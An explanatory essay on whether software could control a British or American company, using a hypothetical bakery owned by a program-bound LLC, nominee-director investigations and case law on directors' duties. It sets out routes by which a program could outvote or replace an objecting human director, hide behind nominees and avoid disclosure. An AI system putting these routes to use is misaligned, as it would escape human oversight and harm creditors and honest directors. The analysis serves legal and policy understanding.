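Suppose the bakery's only shareholder is now Quayside, a foreign LLC whose operating agreement requires it to follow a program that no human can overrule. The bakery's three directors are Ana, who takes the job seriously, and two companies that Quayside also controls, Mill One and Mill Two. The program concludes that the bakery should borrow £400,000 to open a second shop. Ana has read the accounts and objects because she thinks the bakery can't afford the repayments.

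Quayside is foreign because a British company in its place would need a human director of its own, and two British companies can't own each other. LoPucki thought that putting a foreign entity at the top could get around such rules, but would expose the arrangement to the authorities of two countries.

### Outvoting the human

If section 155 is the only rule and the board decides by majority, Ana loses by two votes to one. Mill One and Mill Two need people to speak or sign for them, so three humans may attend the meeting. But the other two are delegates who owe the bakery no director's duties, so of the three, only Ana must consider whether the loan is good for the bakery.

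LoPucki mentions a second way around the British rule. A company satisfies section 155 if its human director holds the seat "by virtue of an office", as a bishop might. LoPucki suggests that the controlling entity could create such an office, and the software could appoint and dismiss its holder at will. Quayside might create the post of bakery supervisor, with the directorship attached, and give it to Ana. If Quayside dismissed her, her successor as supervisor would become the director. Quayside would presumably avoid the shareholders' meeting at which a director facing removal can speak.

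This argument is weaker than the one about outvoting. LoPucki gives it part of a footnote and cites no case in which a job a private company had invented counted as an office of this kind. A court could decide that the wording is meant only for offices that exist in their own right, such as a bishop's. Identity verification, which began after LoPucki wrote, would also slow the replacements, since nobody can now act as a director before passing the check.

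### Instructing and replacing directors

LoPucki's main argument applies in any country where shareholders choose the board, even if every director is human. An owner elects the directors, tells them what to do, and replaces anyone who refuses. He accepts that this is against the law almost everywhere, because directors must act in what they believe to be the company's best interests. But he thinks human shareholders already control boards this way, commonly and effectively, and he sees no reason why it would work less well for a shareholder controlled by software.

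That seems right about the legal power, because the power to remove Ana comes with the shares, whoever or whatever decides how to vote them. The software would also have to detect her refusal and find somebody else, which is not difficult. Bayern thought that even a simple program could follow a formula for hiring a lawyer when somebody sued its company, and recruiting a new director need not be much harder.

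How quickly an owner can remove a director depends on where the company is incorporated. In Delaware, the holder of a majority of the shares can do it by delivering a signed consent to the corporation, without a meeting or any warning. In the UK, Ana can speak at the meeting on her removal. Quayside is the only shareholder, so she would be speaking to its representative, who would have no authority to change the vote. But the procedure takes time, and Ana could use that time to warn the bank.

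Software would probably have more difficulty controlling a company listed on a stock exchange, though perhaps not because of the directors. LoPucki pointed out that in 2017 Mark Zuckerberg held 55.9% of the votes at Facebook and could remove any director without notice, yet prominent businesspeople still sat on its board. He thought such people might also serve under a software-controlled owner if they received suitable assurances, or if nobody told them what the owner was. The greater obstacle was disclosure. American law requires anyone with more than 5% of a listed company's shares to identify themselves, a rule that doesn't apply to the bakery. An entity that reported a controlling stake but no human owners would attract suspicion. To hide the software, it would have to name human shareholders who falsely claimed to control the votes, which is securities fraud.

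### What a ban on corporate directors would change

If the 2015 ban took effect without exceptions, it would remove Mill One and Mill Two from the board. Ana would then be the only director, and the bakery could not take the loan without her approval.

Quayside could respond by appointing two compliant people, such as Tom and one of his friends, who would outvote Ana just as the two companies had. Or it could remove Ana and leave Tom as the sole director, which would require only one human, the same number as section 155 requires today.

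The ban on corporate directors would still make a difference, because Quayside would then need a human director who will obey. While it has corporate directors on the board, it can keep an honest human director and ignore her. The size of the obstacle depends on how easily an owner can hire obedient directors, and there is an established trade in nominee directors.

The planned exception would partly undo the ban. If Mill One and Mill Two qualified for it, they could stay on the bakery's board and again outvote Ana, its honest director, as long as whoever ran them obeyed Quayside. Under the test the government has outlined, Tom could apparently be the sole director of both companies, which would give one compliant man control of two of the board's three votes.

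The table compares the three sets of rules.

| Route to control | Section 155 alone | Full ban | Ban with the planned exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate directors outvote the human | Open | Closed | Open to UK entities whose directors are all verified humans |
| The human sits by virtue of an office that the owner fills and empties | Open if LoPucki is right | Open if LoPucki is right | Open if LoPucki is right |
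| The owner instructs human directors and replaces those who refuse | Open | Open | Open |

The last row doesn't change because the ban limits who can be a director, not who can own shares. Quayside could remain the bakery's only shareholder under all three sets of rules. The UK's rules on disclosing people with significant control wouldn't necessarily reveal a human behind Quayside.

Software can also end up making a company's decisions without an owner like Quayside, if directors get used to following its advice. Bayern and colleagues suggest tracking how often directors consult a system, what they ask it, and how often they cite its answers to justify a decision. A ban on corporate directors would not affect this reliance on software.

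### Rules that leave the humans powerless

In his 2019 essay, Bayern argued that software can govern an American LLC even if the LLC has human members. Whoever writes the operating agreement can require the LLC to follow the program and make the agreement very hard to change, so that any departure needs more support than the members are ever likely to muster. The members are then "powerless figureheads". Bayern calls the obstacles to change "vetogates", a term from political science for the points at which opponents can block a bill.

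His extreme example is an LLC with 1,000 members who barely know one another, 990 of whom must agree to any new decision. If eleven of them refuse or don't turn up, the program stays in charge. In his more realistic version, four supporters of the program agree that nobody can interfere with it unless all four consent, so a member who comes to regret the arrangement can't change it without the other three.

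Bayern contrasts this with an LLC whose founder stays on as the sole member just to satisfy the law. He considers that arrangement fragile because the founder could ordinarily rewrite the agreement at any time and keep the profits. Depending on what the agreement lets her change, one human may therefore have more power over the software than a thousand do.

American courts can dissolve an LLC whose members are deadlocked, but Bayern notes that they rarely do. One New York appeals court held that deadlock justifies dissolution only if the business can't achieve its purpose under its agreement. If a program ran an LLC smoothly, the LLC would probably survive that test, even if its members were very frustrated.

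Bayern's argument is hard to apply to the bakery's board, because a British company's directors have duties under the Companies Act, whereas an LLC's members can settle most matters by contract. The argument is more relevant to Quayside. When an ordinary owner gives a bad instruction, a director can try to change the owner's mind. Quayside may have human members who agree with Ana about the loan, but if its operating agreement works as Bayern describes, they can't withdraw the instruction.

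### The English alternative to a company

Bayern and colleagues examined English law in 2017 and concluded that the need for one human director stops software from "exclusively inhabiting" a company. Ana's seat on the board means that software can't have the company to itself, but it doesn't stop software from controlling the company. Their conclusion is compatible with LoPucki's because he was asking only about control.

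Because a company must have a human director, they thought a limited liability partnership (LLP) would suit software better. Two companies could form an LLP and agree that whatever the program decided would count as the LLP's own act. This relies on what they call the "algorithm-agreement equivalence principle", that a private agreement can adopt a system's output as the acts of a legal entity. They saw nothing in principle to prevent this arrangement, because English law treats LLP agreements much like contracts. The members don't have to register the agreement or even write it down, whereas a company's articles of association are public.

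The two member companies would still have some formal duties, such as authenticating the LLP's accounts. If the companies were British, their human directors would presumably do this, so a human would sign the accounts even though no human had made any of the business's decisions.

The paper also considers whether both members could leave at once, leaving the software in sole control of the LLP. A member who keeps an LLP running for more than six months with fewer than two members becomes personally liable, but here no member would remain to be held liable. The law also does not automatically close an LLP that has lost its members. Even so, the paper describes the arrangement as unlikely to be stable. A creditor could ask a court to wind up the LLP, and the registrar might eventually strike it off because nobody could authenticate its accounts. The paper concludes that an LLP would probably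 work best if it kept at least two members.

### Would the courts put up with it?

Scherer's *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) develops his objection to LLCs with no members. According to Bayern, Scherer treats the idea as absurd and relies largely on statutory definitions. New York's statute, for example, defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so Scherer thinks an organisation stops being an LLC when its last member leaves. Bayern answers that a definition can't override the statute's detailed rules, which allow for periods without members. He adds that Virginia lets people form an LLC before it has any members.

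This part of the dispute hardly affects the bakery, which has a shareholder and a human director. Even if Scherer is right that an LLC can't exist without members, the bakery is still a valid company.

Scherer also notes that New York's statute refers to an LLC's manager as "him or her", which he takes as a sign that the legislature meant humans to have ultimate control. If a British court read a similar intention into section 155, it might object to a board whose only human can always be outvoted. But the section would be weak support for that conclusion, because it lets companies hold every board seat except one. Parliament's recorded concern was to have someone who could answer for the company, and Ana can do that even if she loses every vote. The pronouns are also weak evidence of what New York's legislature intended, since Bayern points out that American statutes often use "his or her"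 for parties that may be companies.

English courts have accepted surprising uses of company law before. Bayern and colleagues cite *Salomon v Salomon*, the 1897 case in which the courts recognised a "one person" company as separate from its owner. Many people had believed that the Companies Act of the time wasn't meant to allow this, but such businesses were already common. Bayern and colleagues expected the courts to be similarly practical about software. The precedent supports their view but doesn't settle the question, because a human still owned and ran Salomon's company.

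Some American legislatures have gone further than the courts. *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) reports that several states had recently changed their laws to accommodate businesses that operate entirely through computer code. These changes make it harder to argue, at least in those states, that a business run by software is an absurd idea, but they don't settle how a British judge should read section 155.

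Courts may also hesitate to undo a company's past transactions if objections to the software's role come late. Bayern imagines a robot that uses an LLC to buy a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbours discover that a robot owns it. He asks what they could sue for, and whether a court would give the seller the house back. The bakery, similarly, might have spent the loan and opened the second shop before anyone objected to how its board had reached its decision, and the bank would want its repayments more than a ruling on who had been in charge. But courts might still stop the arrangement from continuing, or hold the directors liable for going along with it.

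Bayern's last argument is that nobody may ever discover the arrangement. Operating agreements are generally private, so an opponent would have to find out about the arrangement and then prove it, and the people behind it could change the documents or lie about them. The arrangement probably would be hard to detect, but that doesn't show that it is lawful.

### A human who refuses or talks

A human in the structure can also cause trouble for the software. LoPucki acknowledges this when he considers using a person as the nominee shareholder of a foreign company. That person might ignore the program's instructions, or discover that they come from a program and reveal it.

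His warning is about shareholders, and only part of it applies to directors. If a human held the bakery's shares on Quayside's behalf and stopped obeying, that person could replace the board. Ana can't do that, and Quayside can vote her out if she disobeys. The risk of exposure still applies, because Ana can tell the bank or the police what she knows even after she is dismissed. So a director who can't block a decision may still have some influence if the software has something to hide.

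Ana can only reveal what she has seen, though, which might be nothing but emails from Quayside, with no sign of whether a person or a program wrote them. Tom would probably know even less. LoPucki cites research on corruption which found that front men, unlike professional providers, usually confess when the police come after them. Tom's confession would lead the police to Quayside, but they would then need help from abroad to learn who or what controlled it.

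LoPucki and Bayern argue from statutes and hypothetical examples, and neither documents a real company whose human directors followed software's decisions. Bayern and colleagues wrote in 2017 that, to their knowledge, nobody had tested the LLP arrangements in court. The closest real case is LoPucki's BA 230 Corporation, which he formed in Delaware without a board. Delaware law requires a corporation's annual report to name at least one director, but he filed the 2016 report through the state's online form without naming any. In August 2017 the state's website still listed the corporation as in "Good Standing". This shows how little the registry checked, but BA 230 had no human director whom software could outvote or replace.

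## What does the trade in nominee directors show?

Quayside could easily find someone to replace Ana. Agencies have sold the services of nominee directors for decades, mostly to owners who want to keep their names off official records, and journalists have found fees as low as $90.

### What the client gets

A client usually buys a nominee director as an extra from an agency that forms companies. *How the nominee trick works*, by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), describes three documents that keep the real owner in control. Its examples come from the British Virgin Islands (BVI), a Caribbean territory where many offshore companies are registered.

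The nominee signs a declaration promising to obey the owner. In one from 2010, the director of a company called Brad Land undertook to "only act upon instruction from the beneficial owners". The nominee also signs a general power of attorney, which lets the owner open bank accounts, make contracts and collect debts in the company's name, so for most purposes the owner doesn't need to instruct the nominee at all. The nominee signs an undated letter of resignation as well.

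ICIJ presents the undated resignation letter as protection for the nominee, who can supposedly use it to escape liability if there is trouble. But a client who holds the letter can also fill in the date and remove the director the same day, without a shareholders' vote. The campaigning website Tax Research UK found a British agency selling a "deluxe package" that included a company, a nominee director for 12 months, a power of attorney and a resignation letter. The agency posted the papers to the client.

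If Tom signed all three documents, Quayside could use the power of attorney to arrange the £400,000 loan without telling him. He would be even less of a check than when he signed whatever came in the post, because some of the paperwork would no longer reach him.

Some nominees do not sign all three. Two men who shared a flat in London and served as directors of more than 200 companies for Russian clients said they had signed only the resignation letter. Jesse Hester, who supplied nominees from Mauritius, told ICIJ through his lawyer that he was a genuine director who could refuse to sign documents, change a company's instructions to its bank and resign.

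### Who sells it

ICIJ's *‘Fatal Blow’ Against Sham Corporate Directors Not So Fatal After All* describes small teams of nominees who work with formation agencies in other countries. Hester's firm was associated with eight people who together had held directorships in 1,830 BVI companies and 3,613 British ones. A father and son in Vanuatu offered clients a director who could appear on the letterhead as "Lord Stubbington", a manorial title the father had bought.

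Many of these people came from Sark, a Channel island whose 600 inhabitants once held 15,000 directorships, an average of 25 each. In 1999 the UK government had a court disqualify one of the islanders and announced that it had struck a "fatal blow" against the trade. ICIJ found that the nominees had moved to Cyprus, Dubai, Mauritius, Nevis and elsewhere. British law made this easy because the one human director a company must have can live anywhere in the world.

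The sellers mostly defend the service as a way to protect legitimate privacy. The son in Vanuatu said that some clients want to avoid jealous relatives or discrimination against their nationality. Other sellers have described the service less carefully, such as a firm in Panama that promised its nominees would be "completely ignorant to the happenings of your corporation".

### The 2012 investigation

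ICIJ, the *Guardian* and the BBC's *Panorama* published a joint investigation of "sham directors" in November 2012. They used public registers and leaked client records and emails, with most of the leaked material coming from two firms that form offshore companies for other agents. The Center for Public Integrity's *Secrecy for Sale* (2012), which announced the results, counts 28 nominees for more than 21,500 companies, an average of almost 770 each. According to ICIJ's *Faux Corporate Directors Stand in for Fraudsters, Despots and Spies*, some individuals had represented as many as 4,000 companies, though not necessarily all at once, since some may have closed or changed directors before others were formed.

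One of the 28 was Sarah Petre-Mears, a British woman whom official records listed as a director of more than 1,200 companies. ICIJ's *Meet the Queen of Nevis* reports that the British register gave 12 addresses for her, several of them post office boxes, and that the *Guardian* eventually found her home on Nevis. For years a courier had flown out batches of company papers for her to sign in return for cash. She didn't want to discuss it, but an agent who used her services said she had acted as "a genuine nominee" and that every large financial institution used the same arrangement.

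Identity verification would not have stopped her, but it might have helped with Stan Gorin and Erik Vanagels, two names from Latvia that appeared on hundreds of companies. A Ukrainian journalist traced Gorin to an insurance office in Riga, where he denied knowing anything about the companies. The journalist never found Vanagels, but a woman who said she knew him described him as a half-blind vagrant.

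A news report reposted on the blog Giffenman Miscellania found 177,020 British companies with directors in places such as the Channel Islands, Cyprus and the Seychelles. More than 60,000 of these companies were active. According to the report, the directors weren't necessarily shams, because the figure included British expatriates who still ran their own businesses.

The newer count is much larger, but it covers every foreign country and includes only companies whose directors all live abroad. *UK companies with no UK director*, an analysis by the British think tank Tax Policy Associates, puts the number at 900,000. It found signs of fraud 17 times as often among these companies as among those with a director in the UK. Signs of fraud are not proven cases, however, and the comparison can't show how many of the directors are nominees. Tax Policy Associates (2025) blames weak enforcement, since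 directors abroad are likely to ignore fines and criminal prosecution is "out of the question" in practice.

### Half an hour a year

Someone who works full time, or about 2,000 hours a year, could give each of 4,000 companies half an hour a year on average. That might only be enough time to sign the annual accounts without reading them.

| Directorships held by one person | Time per company per year | Example |
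|---|---|---|
| 247 | About 8 hours | A Cayman fund director in 2011 |
| 567 | About 3½ hours | A fund director in 2006 |
| 1,200 | 1 hour 40 minutes | Sarah Petre-Mears |
| 4,000 | 30 minutes | The largest figure ICIJ gives |

These estimates are generous for nominees who also have other jobs, and harsh for directors who have staff or whose companies are inactive all year. They also assume that each person held all their directorships at once.

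The low fee encourages nominees to take on many companies. A nominee who kept all of a $90 fee would earn $1,800 from twenty companies and would need hundreds to make a living.

If each person held 4,000 directorships, 250 people could serve as the required human director for a million companies. The requirement therefore does very little to limit how many companies software could run, unless the law also caps the number of boards one person can join.

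### Directors with hundreds of boards who may do the work

The two fund directors in the table belong to a different and better-paid trade. Hedge funds, which invest money for wealthy people and institutions, often register in the Cayman Islands, where a fund set up as a company needs at least two directors. The *Financial Times* went through thousands of American regulatory filings to identify these directors. It found that at least four people held more than 100 seats each and another 14 held more than 70, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Cayman Islands’ ‘jumbo-directors’* (2011). They charged between $5,000 and $30,000 a year per fund.

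Columbia Journalism Review called such nominees "robo-directors" and thought it impossible for one man to oversee 567 funds. Lowe (2012), a barrister's article titled *How many times can I do this?*, dates that figure to 2006 and mentions that a New York court criticised the man for spending only "a few hours" on a fund that collapsed. A full-time director of 567 funds could give each one only a few hours a year. The *New York Times* covered the same subject in July 2012 under the headline "In Caymans, It's Simple to Fill a Hedge Fund Board".

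The best evidence for the defence comes from *Hedge Fund Boards and the Market for Independent Directors* by Clifford, Ellis and Gerken (2017). They used filings from 2009 to 2013 to study 5,126 offshore funds. They reasoned that if boards existed only to satisfy the law, most funds would appoint just two insiders. But 79% had at least one outside director, although the law didn't usually require any. 7.5% of the outside directors sat on more than 20 boards each, and together they held 51% of all the outside seats.

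Clifford and colleagues think investors value these busy directors because they have a reputation to lose and don't depend on any one fund manager. Directors who had served on failed funds were less likely to get new seats. When a reputable independent director left and the fund didn't find a replacement, investors withdrew 4.7% of its capital in that quarter. Funds with such directors were also 83% less likely to commit fraud, but the study found that better funds attract busier directors, so the directors may explain only part of the lower fraud rate.

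About 81% of the busiest directors worked for firms that share support staff and software among many boards. The largest firm with headquarters in the Cayman Islands had over 200 employees for some 800 funds, or roughly 500 staff hours per fund each year, though not all of that would go to board work. Hedge funds also resemble one another, so a director can reuse what she learns on one board. She could reuse much less across businesses as different as a bakery, a shipping company and a casino.

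Szilagyi and Wong's *The Board of Directors in Hedge Fund Governance* (2012), an early draft, is more critical, describing fund directors as often lacking the skills and incentives for monitoring. Even in a survey that Clifford and colleagues cite, most investors and managers wanted a director to hold no more than 20 to 30 seats, which would allow at least 67 hours for each seat.

So a long list of directorships is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove that someone is a straw director. The fund directors who do real work are watched by investors who can withdraw their money. But Quayside, the bakery's only shareholder, wants a director who does nothing, so nobody in the company would reward Tom for building a reputation for being careful.

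### What a collection of scandals leaves out

Investigators look for abuse, and that affects what they find. *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018), a joint study by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) and the Egmont Group, a network of national financial intelligence units, examined 106 cases and found nominees in a large majority of them. But it included only cases in which people had hidden the ownership of assets, so nominees were likely to be common. The study can't be used to estimate what share of nominees work for criminals.

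Jason Sharman, a political scientist who studies offshore secrecy, told ICIJ that most offshore companies and nominee directors are up to "pretty boring things", but that anyone doing something bad is certain to use a nominee. Tax Journal's *The vast majority of companies and directors comply with the law* reports that the business secretary made a similar point in response to the 2012 investigation. However, the UK held no figures on nominees, so the government couldn't have known how many of them complied.

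Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how many nominees do real work. The fund study covers one industry, and nothing comparable exists here for the employees and professionals who sit on the boards of subsidiaries. The proportion matters less for the question of software, though, because Quayside needs only one obedient nominee, and the investigations leave little doubt that it could find one.

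The joint study classed about half of the lawyers, accountants, company service providers and other intermediaries in its cases as complicit, and the rest as careless or deceived. Only four intermediaries had recognised and reported anything suspicious.

### Would the seller ask who the client is?

Findley, Nielson and Sharman avoided the selection problem by posing as customers. *Global Shell Games*, their 2014 book, describes how they sent 7,456 emails to 3,771 company-formation firms in 181 countries. The emails came from 21 invented consultants who wanted to set up a company confidentially. International standards required the firms to identify the real owner, ordinarily by asking for certified identity documents.

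The researchers chose at random which version of the email each firm received, so they could attribute differences in the replies to differences in the emails. In some versions, the consultant came from a small, rich country with little corruption. In others, the consultant worked in government procurement in a corrupt country, or came from a country associated with terrorism and claimed to work for Islamic charities in Saudi Arabia. Some emails offered to pay extra, and some mentioned the rules.

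About half of the replies didn't ask for certified photo identification, and half of those asked for no photo identification at all. Mentioning international law made no significant difference. Offering extra money made firms less likely to follow the rules. Firms that replied to the corrupt consultant were also less likely to follow them, perhaps because the more careful firms didn't answer him. The terrorism emails received fewer replies, and the firms that did reply were less likely to break the rules.

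Firms in tax havens turned out to be stricter than firms in rich countries. Sharman (2014) adds in *Global Shell Games*, a blog post about the experiment, that a country's official rating from the Financial Action Task Force had almost no connection with what its firms did. Using data from 1,639 firms, Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017) found in *Anonymous shell companies* that the rating for the beneficial ownership rule explained less than 4% of the variation in firms' compliance.

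The emails were requests for companies rather than directors, and some firms might have demanded more documents before completing a sale. Still, the experiment is relevant to the problem of software. Many firms were ready to do business with clients who existed only in the emails, and a program could have sent those emails.

The researchers later tested the next step, opening a bank account. According to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), they formed 12 companies and approached 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries. About a third of the replies that asked for documents didn't specify that the documents had to identify the beneficial owner, so those of any representative, such as a nominee director, would apparently have been enough.

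### How far the comparison with software goes

An offshore nominee usually acts for a human client, and documents can identify that person. One power of attorney, signed by a nominee on Nevis in 2005, named a 36-year-old man in Moscow as the person in control. But investigators don't always find the client. In 2009, Thai forces seized 35 tons of North Korean weapons from a plane that a New Zealand company had hired. The company's only director, Lu Zhang, had worked as a cook at a Burger King in Auckland and signed company documents for $15 each. When Findley and colleagues published their book, nobody had identified the people behind the deal.

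If a nominee acts for software, the search could succeed at every step without leading to a human. A power of attorney has to name a legal person, so Tom's would name Quayside. The Financial Action Task Force's revised standard requires nominees to disclose whose instructions they follow, as Nevis FSRC explains, but Tom could comply by writing "Quayside". The police might then find the person who launched the program, if they were alive and within reach, but that person might no longer control it.

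Most software-run businesses probably won't begin this way. They will have owners, and an owner who is happy to be known can be the director herself. The offshore comparison applies to owners who want to keep their distance from the business, and to businesses like the bakery that have no human owner to appoint.

The software could easily pay Tom from the bakery's account, just as a human client might pay a nominee from company money. His fee would be one of the bakery's smaller bills. The software would first need access to an account, but if the bank has accepted Tom as the company's representative, a power of attorney may be enough to get it.

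It is less certain that Quayside could keep him loyal. Human clients often use people they know, and the joint study of 106 cases lists spouses, children, other relatives and business associates among the informal nominees. Such people have reasons besides a fee to keep quiet. Software would have to rely on strangers. A stranger serving as director could also try to take the company's money, since he may be able to change its instructions to the bank. Quayside could hire lawyers to sue him, but a lawsuit would raise questions about who controls Quayside. A criminal who secretly controls a company has the same difficulty, although he can also send someone to threaten the nominee.

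The authorities can ordinarily offer a nominee leniency in return for evidence against the client. Here Tom would have nobody to testify against, and he might be the only human they could punish, so a nominee who understood this would want more than $90.

He probably wouldn't understand it, because the trade already keeps nominees ignorant. Lu Zhang apparently didn't know about the weapons until officials contacted her. The nominee deals with the agency, which deals with the client. If Tom asked who was behind the bakery, the agency could truthfully name a foreign company and might not know any more itself.

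A bakery, however, is harder to run behind a nominee director than most offshore companies are. Allred and colleagues point out that shell companies produce nothing of substance, so their directors have no practical management to do. A bakery has staff, a landlord and customers who may complain. A miller who hasn't been paid may look up the director and telephone him, and a food inspector may want to meet him. Tom would have more chances to notice that something was wrong than a woman signing papers on Nevis. But if the register gives the agency's address and the software answers the agency's letters, he may not learn that the miller hasn't been paid.

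## What liability does a director face for signing what others decide?

A director who signs whatever somebody else decides may have to pay for the company's losses and may be banned from running any company. Following the owner's instructions is no defence, so Tom takes a legal risk every time he signs for Quayside. That risk protects people only if it changes what he does or who is willing to take his job.

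### Independent judgement and reasonable care

Under section 173 of the *Companies Act 2006*, a director "must exercise independent judgment". The Act's official notes explain that directors must not subordinate their powers "to the will of others". Ana can still take advice, but *Oscars 2026*, a film-themed guide to directors' duties from the law firm RPC, says she must judge for herself whether to follow it. She can also do what Quayside wants, provided she has decided for herself that it is good for the bakery.

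Section 173 has two exceptions. Directors can honour an agreement the company has made that limits their later decisions, and they can act in a way that the company's constitution authorises. A sole shareholder can rewrite the company's articles, so Quayside could try adding an article that requires the directors to follow its program. Tom could then argue that he had not breached section 173 by following the program. But he would still owe the bakery his other duties, and a lender could read the article on the public register.

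Section 174 sets out another of those duties, which is to exercise the care, skill and diligence of a reasonably diligent person. A court starts with the knowledge and experience that anyone doing the director's job should have. It then adds any special knowledge this director has, which can raise the standard but never lower it. Tom therefore can't excuse himself by saying he doesn't understand accounts. If he were a retired accountant, a court would expect more of him.

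Under section 170 of the *Companies Act 2006*, directors owe these duties "to the company", so Ana must oppose a loan that would help Quayside but harm the bakery, even though she is a nominee.

Under the same rule, the bakery would normally be the one to sue. While the bakery can pay its debts, its board and shareholder decide whether it brings a claim, and Quayside is unlikely to have it sue Tom for following Quayside's instructions. As the only shareholder, Quayside could even ratify his negligence, which would end the bakery's claim. Tom is most likely to be sued if the bakery becomes insolvent and a liquidator takes over.

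### What a director can delegate

The leading case on delegation, *Re Barings (No 5)*, came from the collapse of the British bank Barings in 1995. Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, had hidden losses that grew to more than £800 million. He also ran the office that recorded and settled his trades, so nobody independent checked them. His superiors believed his reports of large profits and kept sending him money. The High Court disqualified three of the bank's directors for between four and six years, although none of them had taken part in the fraud.

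The judge accepted that directors can delegate tasks to people below them and trust those people to a reasonable extent. But directors must keep learning enough about the business to do their own job, and they must supervise the work they delegate. How much they must supervise depends on the company and their role in it.

Ana can therefore let software order the flour, set the prices and draft the accounts, but she has to know enough to notice when the results look wrong, and she should ask questions when they look surprisingly good. A program that makes the payments and writes the only reports on them would be in Leeson's position, and Barings suggests that a director who accepts that arrangement is already at fault.

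It is less clear how much trust in software a court would consider reasonable. The Barings judge wrote about trusting the "competence and integrity" of subordinates. Ana could judge a program's competence from its record, but it is hard to say how she would judge its integrity.

### Blank cheques and unread minutes

In *Dorchester Finance v Stebbing* (1977), a money-lending company had one full-time director and two who rarely visited. Those two signed blank cheques, which the full-time director used to make loans the company could not recover. They argued that they could rely on the company's auditors, but the judge held all three directors negligent and liable to compensate the company. All three had accounting experience, which made their inaction harder to excuse.

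Letting software spend from a company's account without a limit could be the modern equivalent of signing a blank cheque. If Tom gives Quayside's program that access to the bakery's account, he approves every future payment without knowing the amount or the recipient. *Dorchester* suggests that he would be liable for the bad ones.

In *Official Receiver v Vass*, the High Court in Manchester disqualified Phil Crowshaw, a Sark islander, from being a director of any UK company. He offered no defence. The government called the ban a "fatal blow" to the nominee trade. *Stamping out the Sark Lark* (Piggott, 1999) reports that Crowshaw was a director of Oldham Vehicle Contracts, a car hire firm that collapsed owing £570,000. He also held directorships or other positions in 1,312 other UK companies. A court also convicted him of five offences over the conduct of another company, although he knew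 nothing about what it had done.

The law didn't limit how many directorships a person could hold, and still doesn't, so Crowshaw broke no rule by holding so many. The objection was that he had taken on responsibilities and ignored them. The same objection would apply to somebody who lent his name to a thousand companies run by software, even if the software ran most of them well.

The most detailed judgment on directors who sign without asking questions is the Cayman Islands Court of Appeal's decision in *Weavering Macro Fixed Income Fund Limited v Peterson and Ekstrom* (2015). The hedge fund's only directors were Stefan Peterson and Hans Ekstrom, the brother and stepfather of Magnus Peterson, who managed its investments. Ekstrom was about 79 when he became a director.

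The fund had promised investors that it would not risk more than 20% of its assets on any one counterparty (the other side of a trade). From 2005, Magnus Peterson filled the fund's accounts with fictitious contracts with a nearly worthless company he had founded. By the end of 2008 the accounts valued these contracts at $626.6 million. He also wrote the minutes of the fund's board meetings from a template, and the directors signed them. In nearly every set, he wrote that the manager was keeping to the investment limits.

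In November 2008 the fund's administrator sent the directors a report that, for the first time, named the company on the other side of the contracts. The name was in four lines on the seventh page. Ekstrom admitted he hadn't read that page, and Stefan Peterson said he had missed the reference. Over the next few months the fund paid $141 million to investors who were leaving, far more than their shares were worth.

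The trial judge found that the directors "signed what was put in front of them" and never intended to do their jobs. In 2011 he ordered each of them to pay $111 million. The appeal court agreed that both men had failed to take proper care, but it set the order aside because the fund's articles protected its directors from liability unless they were guilty of "wilful neglect or default". The court held that this required a director to know that he was breaching his duty, or to suspect it and carry on regardless, and that this had not been proved about either man.

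Under such a clause, a director who never thinks about his duties may be safer than one who worries about them. If Ana suspected she should check the software and didn't, she could be liable, while Tom, who never thought of checking it, might not be. The trial judge had tried to avoid this result by protecting only directors who "do their incompetent best".

A British bakery couldn't protect Tom in this way, because the Companies Act voids any provision that exempts a director from liability to the company for negligence. If the Weavering fund had been a UK company, the finding of carelessness would probably have been enough to make both directors liable.

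Another passage of the appeal judgment is more reassuring for people like Ana. The Court of Appeal of the Cayman Islands thought that directors could properly sign documents they had read and that looked proper, on the advice of people who had considered the company's interests. The case concerned a fund whose directors had left the daily work to professional firms. A director who signs a program's proposals could try to rely on the same reasoning, but she would have to persuade a court that a program can consider a company's interests, or that somebody else had done so.

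### Directors who blame the software

Directors have already blamed a computer system in an English court. *ES Manufacturing Ltd, Re* (2026), a High Court judgment from April, concerned a family company that hired out construction equipment. The company had obtained much of the equipment through hire purchase, so lenders owned each item until the company finished paying for it. When the company failed, 218 items were missing. The directors said the stock system had not marked 65 road rollers as belonging to lenders, so nobody had known to pay off the lenders when the company sold the rollers.

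The judge answered that "the IT issue is no excuse". Nobody had identified the supposed error, and he thought it would have made no difference because the system only carried out the directors' own practice of selling equipment first and paying the lenders afterwards. The directors had also left the stock system to one employee and lost control of it.

The judge said he intended to ban Helen James, the finance director, and her son Christopher, the managing director, for eight years each. He proposed four years for Nigel James, who had spent his time designing robots and left the stock to the others. Nigel had still signed 13 of the 25 agreements at issue because he "happened to be there" when the broker needed a signature.

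Nigel's position resembles Tom's, although he did real work for the company. But the case offers little guidance on a director who tests good software and checks its results, only for it to fail anyway. The judge repeated that the authorities face a heavy burden when they try to ban someone for incompetence alone, and called this a case of gross incompetence. Ana would probably be safe if she had supervised the software sensibly.

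The stock system was an ordinary database, and no English court seems to have ruled yet on a director who followed an AI system's advice. Commentators mostly expect the existing duties to apply. South Africa's latest corporate governance code, King V, came out in 2025, and Bizcommunity's *King V and the Companies Act* warns that directors can't simply blame an "AI adviser" when things go wrong. A court may look to a governance code when deciding what a careful director would have done, even though the code is not a criminal statute.

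*Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the duty to act in a company's best interests is flexible enough to cover decisions about adopting AI, but describes the duty as "rarely enforced". It also notes that few scholars have studied what AI means for directors' duties. It says directors already use AI to get through their board papers and to write challenging questions for meetings. If Ana used the bakery's own software to prepare her questions about its proposals, the minutes would record good questions but would be weak evidence of independent judgement.

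A director can also be liable for failing to stop somebody else's decision. Mondaq's *fiduciary duties owed by the ultimate boss in de jure directorship roles* describes a Privy Council case about a Ms Chen, who had resigned but was still legally a director. She was the sole signatory on one of the company's accounts, and she did nothing to stop a fellow director from misusing its money. The court held that she should have taken reasonable steps to prevent the misuse. If Ana can block the software's payments at the bank, she may likewise breach her duty by failing to block a bad one.

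### Who else could be liable?

Under the Companies Act, a shadow director must be "a person", which can mean a human or a company but not a program. If a director follows a program's instructions for years, a court has to look for a person behind the program to identify a shadow director.

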